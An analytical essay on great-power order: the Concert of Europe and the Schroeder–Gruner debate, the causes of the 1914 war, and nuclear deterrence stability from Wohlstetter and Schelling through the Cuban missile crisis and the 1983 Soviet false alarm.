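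A sceptic can explain much of the Belgian case. France withdrew under threat of war, Prussia feared France, and Russia was busy in Poland. But Lascurettes is too quick to call the sceptics' position untenable. Self-interest and fear were just as common in 1740, yet they did not produce a conference that worked for years on one small country's borders. Lindley, whose view falls between the two sides, thinks the main gain was transparency, because regular meetings helped the powers learn what the others wanted and would fight for. That would reduce Fearon's problem of private information. Palmerston's threats in 1831 concerned a specific prince and a specific army, and the French understood exactly what they had to do to avoid a war.

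### Was the Concert led by two hegemons?

Schroeder rejects the view, found in most of these explanations, that the Concert was an order among five comparable powers. Classics of Strategy, a website on strategic thought, quotes him as writing that the "essential power relations were hegemonic, not balanced". If he is right, the Concert may not be an example of order without a hegemon.

Schroeder thinks that Britain and Russia together were too strong for Austria, Prussia and France to balance, and that when the two agreed, as they did at several important moments, they decided the outcome. Britain was an island with the strongest navy and the most wealth, and Russia was enormous and lay on the far edge of the Continent. The other three were weaker and much easier to attack. Schroeder's *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* describes the result as a dual hegemony, British in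 western Europe and Russian in the east. The other powers tolerated it because the two leaders rarely used their power and left them smaller spheres of influence, such as Austria's in Italy.

On this view, the powers also restrained one another in a different way, which Schroeder calls grouping. They kept a troublesome state inside the group and jointly pressed it to respect treaties and accepted rules, instead of forming a hostile alliance against it. His best example is the crisis of 1840, when the ruler of Egypt threatened the Ottoman Sultan. France wanted to lead the response with Britain, but Britain preferred to work with Russia, and Austria and Prussia joined them. France prepared for war but backed down when the four held together, and Austria and Prussia helped it do so without humiliation.

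The German historian Wolf Gruner replied to Schroeder in *American Historical Review*. *Was There a Reformed Balance of Power System or Cooperative Great Power Hegemony?* (1992) describes the Vienna system as a reformed balance of power among several states, with built-in checks. Gruner argues that its designers did not intend a hegemonic system, and that its driving forces were more complex than Schroeder allows. In *The Reconstruction of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars and the Vienna System*, he adds that secondary powers and intermediary bodies were part of the balance, and that a common European culture and history held it together.

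Some of the disagreement is about words. Schroeder separates "balance of power", in which states check force with force, from "equilibrium", a wider balance of rights, status and security. Kronenbitter objects that this distinction fits the language of the time poorly and seems arbitrary. The founders' intentions also do little to resolve the disagreement, because Schroeder is describing how power was distributed, and a dual hegemony could exist without anyone at Vienna planning it.

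The Belgian case partly supports both Schroeder and Gruner. Britain largely decided what France could and could not do there, as Schroeder would expect. But Britain needed a French army to force the Dutch out of Antwerp, and Russia, supposedly the other hegemon, could not save a king it wanted to save. The bargaining over Saxony in 1815 also looks more like Gruner's system, since Austria and France helped Britain block Russia and Prussia. Schroeder himself wrote in 1986 that Russia was never the arbiter of Europe after 1815 and did not even dominate central Europe.

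The Concert still counts as an order without a hegemon, because neither Britain nor Russia could dictate to all the others, least of all to each other. But its members were unequal, and the two strongest had unusually little to fear from attack, so they could wait, consult and pass up opportunities. The Concert is therefore better evidence about a world with two secure leaders and several weaker powers than about one in which many equally exposed actors check one another.

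### Who paid for the peace?

The great powers kept their peace partly at the expense of people who wanted different governments or countries of their own. In 1821, after the Congress of Laibach, Austrian troops invaded Naples and ended its new constitution. French troops did much the same in Spain two years later. The encyclopedia article *Concert of Europe* notes that the powers treated both invasions as acts in the general interest, which was easier to accept because Austria and France avoided gaining territory. The rule against territorial gain that protected Belgium from partition thus also helped restore absolute monarchs.

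The victors of 1815 had also not restored several older states. Of the former republics, Genoa went to the king of Sardinia and Venice to Austria, while Saxony, a kingdom, survived in reduced form. The Poles fared worst, as Russia, Prussia and Austria divided their lands again at Vienna. The three powers promised to respect Polish nationality but kept their promises badly. Russia crushed the Polish revolt of 1830–31, and no foreign government came to the Poles' aid. Schroeder calls Poland the cement of the eastern alliance, because the three powers that held it all had an interest in keeping it divided.

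Small states that already existed did better. Schroeder claims that they were safer from conquest by a great power between 1815 and 1848 than at any time before or since. They could also resist the great powers for a surprisingly long time, as William did. Lascurettes cites data showing that no European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859, though Austria annexed the Free City of Cracow, the last formally independent piece of Poland, in 1846. But safety from conquest did not give small states an equal say. Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, described the great powers' attitude to the rest of Europe as a "custodial duty" (cited in Security History Network 2019). In the Belgian case, the five powers drew the border and told both sides to accept it. Belgium became a secure country, but eastern Limburg and Luxembourg went back to William, though many people there had supported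 the revolution.

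## How did the European order break down by 1914?

In August 1914 Austria, Britain, France, Germany and Russia went to war with one another. The same five powers had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839 (Prussia had since become the core of Germany), yet the German army marched to France through Belgium. The Concert had been weakening for decades, although scholars disagree about when it stopped working.

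### From Troppau to the revolutions of 1848

The quarrel at Troppau over intervention weakened the powers' trust in one another. Castlereagh killed himself in 1822, and his successor, George Canning, reportedly welcomed a return to "Every nation for itself and God for us all!" After 1830 Palmerston encouraged liberal movements abroad and sometimes gave them material help, which made the eastern monarchies more determined to suppress them. Even so, the powers settled the Belgian question and the crisis of 1840.

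In 1848, revolutions broke out across much of Europe. Metternich, who had directed Austrian policy since before the Congress of Vienna, fled the country. France became a republic and elected Napoleon's nephew as president, and in 1852 he made himself Emperor Napoleon III. Lascurettes thinks these revolutions fatally weakened the Concert by bringing in leaders who had little experience of it and had to answer to their publics.

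The powers still enforced the 1815 settlement for a few more years. When Prussia backed a German revolt against Danish rule in Schleswig in 1848, Russia, supported by Britain and France, pressed Prussia into an armistice. Russian troops helped Austria defeat the Hungarians in 1849 and then went home. In 1850 Prussia gave up a plan to unite much of Germany under its own leadership after Austria mobilised against it.

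### The Crimean War and the loss of an enforcer

Napoleon III wanted to loosen the settlement of 1815, and a dispute with Russia over who should protect Christians in the Ottoman Empire gave him an opportunity. In July 1853 Tsar Nicholas I occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube. Diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise, but it failed, and in 1854 Britain and France joined the Ottomans in a war against Russia.

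Nicholas seems to have misjudged the other powers. Slantchev suggests that he thought France would not dare to fight and expected Austria to support him in return for his help in 1849. Austria instead made him leave the principalities but never joined the fighting, which antagonised both sides. The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea.

Slantchev argues that this war ended the Concert because Russia, which had done the most to enforce it, now wanted to overturn part of the settlement. France and Prussia then had much less to fear. He supports this by comparing the Schleswig crises of 1848 and 1864. Both began when Denmark tried to bind the duchy more closely to itself with a new constitution and German nationalists objected. Russia restrained Prussia in 1848 but stood aside in 1864, when a conference in London failed and Prussia and Austria took Schleswig by force.

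Nationalism was strong in both crises, so it alone cannot explain the difference. Russia's absence was one change, but in 1864 Austria also fought on Prussia's side, and Prussia had a much bolder minister, Otto von Bismarck.

More wars soon followed. France helped the kingdom of Sardinia defeat Austria in 1859, which opened the way to a united Italy. Prussia beat Austria in 1866, and that war ended the German Confederation, perhaps the most important of Schroeder's intermediary bodies. Prussia then beat France in 1870–71, and Bismarck united Germany under the Prussian king. While France was losing, Russia renounced the Black Sea restrictions. Germany's annexation of Alsace and part of Lorraine made an alliance with France almost impossible.

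### Bismarck's alliances and the two blocs

After 1871 Bismarck was satisfied with Germany's borders and wanted mainly to keep France isolated. He allied with Austria in 1879 and with Italy in 1882. In 1887 he signed a secret treaty with Russia in which each promised to stay neutral in most wars the other might fight. These agreements were awkward to combine because Austria and Russia were rivals in the Balkans, but they gave Germany some influence over both.

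Kaiser Wilhelm II dismissed Bismarck in 1890, and the new government let Germany's treaty with Russia lapse. Russia and France, each without a strong ally, formed an alliance by 1894. Britain then settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, partly because the growing German navy worried it. By 1914 Germany, Austria and Italy faced France and Russia, with Britain leaning towards the second group.

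Scholars date the Concert's end differently because the powers still met throughout this period. Henry Kissinger and Lindley place it in the 1820s, when the powers split over revolution and their leaders largely stopped meeting in person. Schroeder, Slantchev and Lascurettes place it around 1848–1856, when the powers stopped settling territorial changes jointly. Müller (2019), in *The Concert of Europe*, argues that it lasted until the eve of the First World War. He notes that meetings were most frequent between 1849 and 1869, that none of the wars in that period spread across the whole continent, and that no great powers fought each other in the next 43 years.

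Frequent meetings are weak evidence that the Concert was working well, because governments meet more often when there is more trouble, as Müller recognises. If the Concert's main principle was joint consent to territorial change, the middle date fits best. After 1871 the powers still consulted one another, and this could produce a settlement when they all wanted one, as it did over the Balkans in 1912–13.

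### Four causes of the decline

Germany's rise was harder to absorb than earlier changes because much of it took place inside Germany's own borders. Its population grew from about 41 million in 1871 to about 67 million by 1913, and by then the country made more than twice as much steel as Britain. The Vienna settlement had matched territory to military strength, but a conference could not redistribute industry in the same way. Slantchev accepts that an order based on territory could not survive the rapid economic growth of a power that wanted to change it.

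Alliances also became less flexible than in the eighteenth century. By 1914 Germany had only one dependable great-power ally, Austria-Hungary, and feared losing it. France likewise feared losing Russia, and from 1912 it backed Russian policy in the Balkans more firmly. Some flexibility remained, since Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and later joined the other side, and Britain had no treaty that obliged it to fight for France.

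Nationalism and mass politics made it harder for governments to make concessions. Bethmann Hollweg, the German Chancellor, complained in 1909 that no one could conduct foreign policy with "these idiots", meaning the nationalist agitators. An admiral close to the Kaiser later blamed the same pressure for German policy in 1914. Both statements are partly self-serving, since they shift blame from the government to the public. Müller also points out that the powers often managed nationalism by recognising new states, including Greece, Romania and Bulgaria. This helped little when nationalists wanted land that belonged to a great power, as Serbian nationalists wanted Austrian Bosnia.

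The fading memory of Napoleon is the weakest of the four explanations for 1914. Few of the Concert's founders, who had shared a fear of another general war, were still in office by the 1850s. But Nesselrode, who had been at the Congress of Vienna, was still Russia's foreign minister when the Crimean War began. The powers also kept the peace from 1871 to 1914, when almost nobody remembered Napoleon. Complacency may have done more harm by 1914. Müller suggests that so many crises had been settled that people expected the next one to be settled too.

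### The July Crisis

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Austria blamed Serbia, and in early July Germany promised to support whatever action Austria took. On 23 July Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to accept demands that it expected Serbia to reject. It had waited until the French president left Russia, so that France and Russia would find it harder to coordinate. The British Foreign Secretary, Grey, proposed a conference of ambassadors, but Germany declined, and on 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia.

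Armies now began to mobilise, which meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. This could multiply an army's strength within two weeks. Russia first announced that it would mobilise only against Austria, but its generals then told the government that they had no plan for this. They said that improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables they needed for a war with Germany. The Tsar ordered full mobilisation on 30 July.

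Under a plan General Schlieffen had developed years before, Germany would send most of its army against France and then turn east before Russia was ready. Each day that Russia mobilised and Germany did not therefore left Germany less time to defeat France. The route to France also ran through the Belgian railway junction at Liège, whose bridges and tunnels the Germans needed intact. Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, thought they could capture the junction only by attacking immediately, before the Belgians fortified the ground between its forts. Russia could in principle mobilise and wait, but German mobilisation led straight to an invasion. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August whether the whole army could go east instead, Moltke told him it could not.

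Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) collects evidence that other leaders also thought tiny delays could decide the war. Joffre, the French commander, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. Russian leaders remembered 1912, when Austria had secretly mobilised near their border. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently hoped to mobilise against Germany in secret too. But according to one account, the German ambassador astonished the ministry the morning after Russia ordered general mobilisation by arriving with one of the red posters that called up the reservists.

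Governments usually detected signs of secret mobilisation within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two. Van Evera estimates that moving first gained a state two to four days at most, because it would be a day or two ahead of its rival instead of a day or two behind. Leaders described delays of one to three days as dangerous, so the possible gain was large enough to tempt them to move first.

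Van Evera concludes that the war was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", meaning that leaders acted partly because they thought rivals were about to move. France delayed full mobilisation until Germany had sent ultimatums to both France and Russia, so the fear of being late did not determine every decision. Germany also seems to have decided on war when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew about the full one, so a better Russian plan might have changed little.

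### The cult of the offensive and its critics

A lead of two days matters only if an attacker can use it to win something large. Van Evera argues that Europeans believed an attacker could, because of a "cult of the offensive", a widespread faith that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short. But machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured defenders, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had recently shown.

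Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, offered a calculation to prove that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the margin is 10,000. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and Foch left out that defenders in trenches are much harder to hit than men crossing open ground.

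Van Evera argues that this mistake made nearly every other danger worse. It encouraged Germany to think it needed a larger empire and could win one, and it made the army's fixed plans seem too risky to change. It also made small shifts in the size of armies look like matters of survival. If leaders had understood how strong the defence was, Russia could have mobilised late and Germany could have tolerated a weaker Austria.

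In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber (2007) rejects this account of Germany. Using newer historical research, he argues that German leaders understood modern weapons, expected a long and bloody war, and provoked it anyway because they wanted to dominate the Continent. He also denies that they lost control of events or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. Jack Snyder, whose work on pre-war military planning was one of Van Evera's sources, replied to him in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Correspondence*.

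Lieber has a good case against any claim that German leaders simply stumbled into war. Many of the confident German statements that Van Evera quotes come from speeches, newspapers and popular books, and a general who promises the public a quick victory may not privately expect one. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years before 1914 that a future war would be long and exhausting.

But Lieber's argument is about Germany, while Van Evera's best evidence for the fear of secret mobilisation comes from Russia and France. Van Evera says the Germans apparently did not think either side could mobilise secretly. Speed also matters to a country that expects a long war against two enemies, because it would want to seize as much as it could before both were ready. The two accounts are therefore easier to combine than they first appear, with Germany choosing to risk war and Russia and France responding in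 haste.

Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, adds that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others to act. This helps explain why each government could think it was up to others to stop. But no explanation of 1914 is secure. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes more than a century of debate in which each consensus has been fragile and short-lived.

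### The German fear of 1917

A preventive attacker expects its rival to be stronger later and prefers to fight now, whereas a pre-emptive attacker thinks its rival is about to strike. Russia had begun a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 percent over four years, and it was building railways in Poland that would carry troops to the German border faster. German planners expected these changes to be complete by about 1916 or 1917. Germany's war plan relied on Russia being slow to mobilise, so the changes would ruin it.

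The German foreign minister, Jagow, later recalled that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 to aim his policy at provoking war soon, while Germany could still win. During the war Bethmann admitted that it had been preventive "in a certain sense". Austrian leaders reasoned similarly about Serbia and Russia. Germany had helped create the threat it feared, because its army increases after 1912 prompted larger ones in Russia and France.

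These statements don't prove that fear was the main motive. Jagow's predecessor had admitted in 1910 that nobody else would start a war if Germany did not. A government that wanted to dominate Europe would also prefer to fight before Russia grew stronger, so the timing fits ambition as well as fear. The motive matters because a reliable limit on Russian power might have satisfied a frightened Germany but not an ambitious one.

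### Information, commitment and haste

The Crimean War began largely because Nicholas did not know what the other powers would do. The wars after it had more to do with commitment. Everyone knew what the 1815 borders were, but no strong power was still willing to defend them.

In 1914, states again lacked reliable information about each other's intentions. Van Evera thinks that German leaders preferred a war against France and Russia to the status quo, but probably preferred the status quo to a war that also included Britain. They hoped until late July that Britain would stay out, and tried to slow Austria down once that looked unlikely. Grey could not warn Germany as plainly as Palmerston had warned France in 1831, because his cabinet had not agreed to fight.

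Germany feared how strong Russia would be by 1917. This was a commitment problem, since no promise Russia made in 1914 could bind it once it was stronger. Arms limits might have helped, but other powers, particularly Britain, had resisted them when Russia proposed some. Müller thinks the Concert's failure to deal with the arms race contributed considerably to its end.

Haste made both problems harder to solve. The London conference had spent years on Belgium, but in 1914 governments had days to work out what their rivals intended. Some of the haste was deliberate, since Austria gave Serbia only 48 hours to answer its ultimatum and Germany refused a conference. Germany's plan to take Liège by surprise left even less time.

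Haste probably did not cause the war by itself. In the winter of 1912–13 the great powers had much the same railways, war plans and military beliefs. Austria and Russia kept extra troops under arms for months, but ambassadors in London still negotiated a settlement. In July 1914 Austria wanted a war with Serbia, and Germany was willing to risk a much larger one.

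## What has kept nuclear deterrence stable, and how close has it come to failing?

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, although nuclear missiles should have made a hasty attack even more likely than in the July Crisis of 1914. In 1914 a lead of two or three days looked large enough to decide a war. A nuclear missile can cross from one continent to another in about half an hour, and a surprise attack might destroy a country's forces before they left the ground. The usual explanation for why the two countries avoided war is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Both governments worked deliberately for years to create that condition, and some scholars doubt that it was ever as secure as people believed.

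### Why owning bombs was not enough

During the 1950s, many politicians and strategists thought that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs, compared two such countries to scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, who worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, attacked this belief in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He expected deterrence in the 1960s to require hard choices and constant effort.

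Wohlstetter's main point was that the ability to strike first is different from the ability to strike second. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking America would be madness even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and America had only ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a direct hit, he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

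A force meant for retaliation, he argued, has to clear six hurdles:

- operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, which leaders must be able to make and communicate;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
- get past the enemy's fighters and missiles;
- destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

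Failing at any one of them is enough to make the force useless, and the enemy can plan its attack around the weakest.

Wohlstetter compared existing and planned American weapons and found that none did well at every hurdle. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile would be hard to find, but an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that gave the orders. Bombers already in the air would also survive, and they could turn back after a false alarm, whereas nobody could reliably recall a missile. But in 1956 the average American bomber spent only about four percent of its time in the air, and keeping a third of the force aloft would have been extremely expensive. Minuteman, a missile small enough to shelter underground, could carry few decoys and only a modest warhead. Wohlstetter calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected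 city of 900,000, but that it might take sixty if they had good blast shelters.

Spreading the forces over more bases helped only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and an enemy missile that could destroy it cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about a tenth as much as the defender.

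Wohlstetter also argued that the horror of nuclear war was not enough to prevent it. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders faced a revolt in eastern Europe, or expected an American attack, they might see striking first as the smaller risk.

He overestimated how soon the danger would arrive, since American satellites showed by 1961 that the Soviet Union had built very few long-range missiles. Secrecy also misled people who thought the balance was stable. One of them, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Patrick Blackett, wrote in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Two years later, it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen bombs.

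### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If their forces are vulnerable, two countries may attack each other even though neither wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would like to leave quietly, and the householder would like to let him. But each might shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

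Schelling built a model to test whether such fears could reinforce one another between rational opponents. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack is worth 0. A side that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. There is also some chance *P* that the rival will attack without good reason, perhaps through madness or an accident. If *P* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a rational state waits. If *P* is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so it attacks. In general, if a successful surprise is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, a rational state attacks when *P* exceeds 1 − *h*.

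Below the tipping point, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack, so mutual fear does not build. Above it, both attack at once. The tipping point depends heavily on the value of surprise, *h*. If *h* is 0.9, a 10 percent chance of a senseless attack is enough to start a war. If *h* is close to 0, a state has almost no reason to strike first, even against a rival that seems quite likely to attack senselessly.

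Schelling recognised that frightened people may not behave like this. If each man's nervousness makes the other more nervous, and nervous men sometimes shoot when they would prefer not to, the fears do build on each other. The model also assumes that both sides know *P*, but leaders in a real crisis can only guess it.

Strangely, the model implies that a state may gain by reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack on its rival. Schelling compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each put a padlock on the vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

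The same reasoning applies to weapons. Like Fearon, Schelling uses the example of gunfighters: if both were sure to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain much by drawing first. He concludes that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. He therefore thought Americans should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were as hard to find as their own, because Soviet leaders would then have less reason to fire early. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found a way first, but Schelling thought Americans should hope the search would fail.

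Larger arsenals can also be safer than smaller ones. Suppose an attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at, and the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if the defender has 800, more than 2,400. Disarmament could therefore make a first strike easier, although Schelling warned that this simple example was not a strong argument for an arms race.

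This kind of stability is morally troubling because, as in the old practice of exchanging hostages to which Schelling compares it, each side holds hostages, but now they are the other country's whole population. This stability also makes protecting missiles more important than protecting cities. A defence with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be a poor one, but a defence that saved half the country's missiles might be enough to deter the attack.

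### Submarines, silos and the ABM Treaty

The first American submarine armed with Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Two years later, the first Minuteman missiles entered service in underground silos, and part of the bomber force stood ready to take off within minutes. To prevent retaliation, an attacker now had to defeat three kinds of forces, each with different weaknesses. The Soviet Union built large numbers of silos and missile submarines later in the decade. Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, suggested in the late 1960s that US forces that survived an attack should still be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. By the early 1970s, each country could do damage on that scale to the other.

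Missile defences could have undone this. A country that can intercept 100 warheads gains little protection against an attack with 1,000. But if it strikes first and leaves its enemy with only 100, it might stop them all. Even a defence too small to stop a full attack can therefore make a first strike more attractive, which gives the other side a reason to build more missiles to overcome it.

To deal with this problem, the two governments agreed in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty, 1972) not to defend their whole territories. Each could build two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be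 on the edge of the country and face outwards, since radars in the interior could have guided a national defence.

Neither side had to rely much on the other's promises, because a national missile defence would have taken years to build and satellites could have detected the work, giving the other side time to respond. An agreement can overcome Fearon's commitment problem in this way without anyone to enforce it.

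But the ABM Treaty did not limit missiles with several warheads, which both countries deployed in the 1970s. One missile with ten warheads could threaten several silos, so silos became less secure and the missiles inside them became more valuable targets. Either party could also withdraw from the treaty on six months' notice. The United States did so to build defences against smaller nuclear powers, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *ABM Treaty*.

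### The stability-instability paradox

If nuclear war is too dangerous for anyone to start, a state may feel safer starting a small war. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart suggested in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely but limited aggression more likely. Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) traces the later history of this idea. Most people who write about it cite a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Krepon went back to the essay and found that Snyder reported the view that a stable nuclear balance makes lower levels of violence less stable, but added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

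The opposite argument is that a small war could grow into a nuclear one, so fear of nuclear war deters small wars too. Which effect is stronger depends on how confident leaders are that they can keep a war small. American and Soviet leaders armed opposing sides in many wars, but they tried hard to keep their own troops from fighting each other.

India and Pakistan have been a test of the paradox since both openly acquired nuclear weapons in 1998. They fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, came close to a larger war after an attack on the Indian parliament in 2001, and faced another crisis after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. Krepon thinks these events contradict the prediction that nuclear weapons would calm the region. Optimists such as Waltz reply that none became a full-scale war. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days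 and then stopped, which did little to settle the disagreement.

Krepon also notes that the worst crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, happened in roughly the first fifteen years of their nuclear rivalry. Each side still knew little about the other's forces, and they had not yet worked out unspoken rules about what to avoid. One rivalry cannot prove a general pattern, but any new one would probably begin under the same conditions.

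### Cuba, October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion, and probably to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. After an American spy plane photographed the sites, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the US military prepared to invade. By 27 October the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Four years earlier, Wohlstetter had criticised the plan to put Jupiters near the Soviet Union, arguing that they would be too exposed to be much use for retaliation.

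Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads for use against an invasion. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American intelligence detected no nuclear warheads on the island. Analysts mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. They saw the Luna launchers, which could use nuclear or conventional warheads, but planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads had come with them. If the United States had invaded, the cruise missiles would probably have destroyed the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

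It is still unclear whether Soviet officers in Cuba had the authority to use these weapons without asking Moscow. They were physically able to, whereas the longer-range missiles apparently required codes from Moscow. The Soviet Defence Ministry had drafted an order letting commanders use tactical weapons against an invasion if they lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, although several veterans said he had given the same instruction orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding any use without its permission. The Archive nevertheless concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used the weapons against an American landing. The cable makes this less certain, but a commander under heavy attack might have disobeyed it.

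The tactical weapons could not help deter an invasion because Kennedy did not know they were there. Each side tends to hide what it has, which is consistent with Fearon's account of private information, and here the secrecy removed a strong reason for caution. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Castro later said he would have approved of using the weapons, though he would probably have had no say in the decision.

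Castro refused to admit United Nations inspectors, so the Americans checked Soviet compliance by watching ships. They were satisfied enough to end the quarantine on 20 November, unaware that nearly a hundred Soviet nuclear weapons were still in Cuba, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* points out. Moscow had planned to train the Cubans to use them. But its envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, decided that Castro was too hard to control, and a Soviet ship took the warheads home on 1 December.

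Another danger arose at sea on 27 October, when American ships and aircraft were trying to force four Soviet submarines near Cuba to the surface. Each submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. According to an account from the National Security Archive (2022), the submarine B-59 came up at night to recharge its batteries, and American planes flew low over it with searchlights on, firing cannon close by. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the torpedo officer.

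The evidence for the order is second-hand, since the men who described it had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov was there, but his only known public account does not mention his own part or any call for a nuclear torpedo. He did say that the captain could easily have dived and concluded that war had begun. Savitsky seems to have badly misread the situation for a few minutes, but the evidence is weaker for the popular version, in which one man vetoed a nuclear launch.

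The warheads in Cuba and the torpedo on B-59 were dangerous because frightened officers far from Moscow could physically use them. The danger came from Wohlstetter's hurdles of peacetime control and communication, not from a plan for a surprise attack on the United States.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In the autumn of 1983 the danger came from a warning system, at a time when relations between the superpowers were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet leaders feared these could hit their command centres within minutes.

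Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker near Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had not been sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

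Petrov probably did not single-handedly prevent a nuclear war, though some accounts claim he did. He could not launch any missiles, and his superiors would probably have waited for radar to confirm the attack before recommending a launch. But radar can detect incoming missiles only once they rise above the horizon, so waiting would have left Soviet leaders perhaps fifteen minutes to decide.

Schelling thought that if forces were invulnerable, there would be less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. A government that is sure its forces will survive can wait to see whether any warheads land. In 1983 the Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on missiles in silos, which American planners could target, and usually had only a small part of its submarine fleet at sea. This gave the Soviet government some reason to consider firing first, which made errors in its warning system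 much more dangerous.

### Was the second strike ever secure?

Most scholars writing about mutually assured destruction assume that submarines and mobile missiles are almost impossible to find. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that they overstate the difficulty, and that the United States developed a substantial ability to track both during and after the Cold War, with important successes. Underwater microphones had already picked up Soviet submarines during the Cuban missile crisis, and the first large class of Soviet missile submarines was noisy enough for American submarines to follow. The Soviet navy later kept many of its missile submarines close to home, where it could protect them.

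Lieber and Press (2017) make a similar argument about counterforce today, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Weapons have become more accurate and sensors better at finding targets, while negotiated cuts have reduced the number of targets. Either change could be good for stability on its own, but together they make a disarming strike easier. They conclude that countries need several kinds of retaliatory force, in case a rival learns how to destroy one of them.

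Schelling's arithmetic shows how much more vulnerable a force becomes when attacking missiles are more effective and the force itself is smaller. If an attacking missile destroys its target four times out of five, the attacker needs about 1,200 missiles to reduce a force of 800 to 100, half as many as if each missile succeeded only half the time. If a treaty has already cut the defender's force to 200, the attacker can fire two missiles at each and expect about eight to survive. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) adds that widespread sensors and data analysis may soon expose moving targets, including submarines, a risk that AI could increase.

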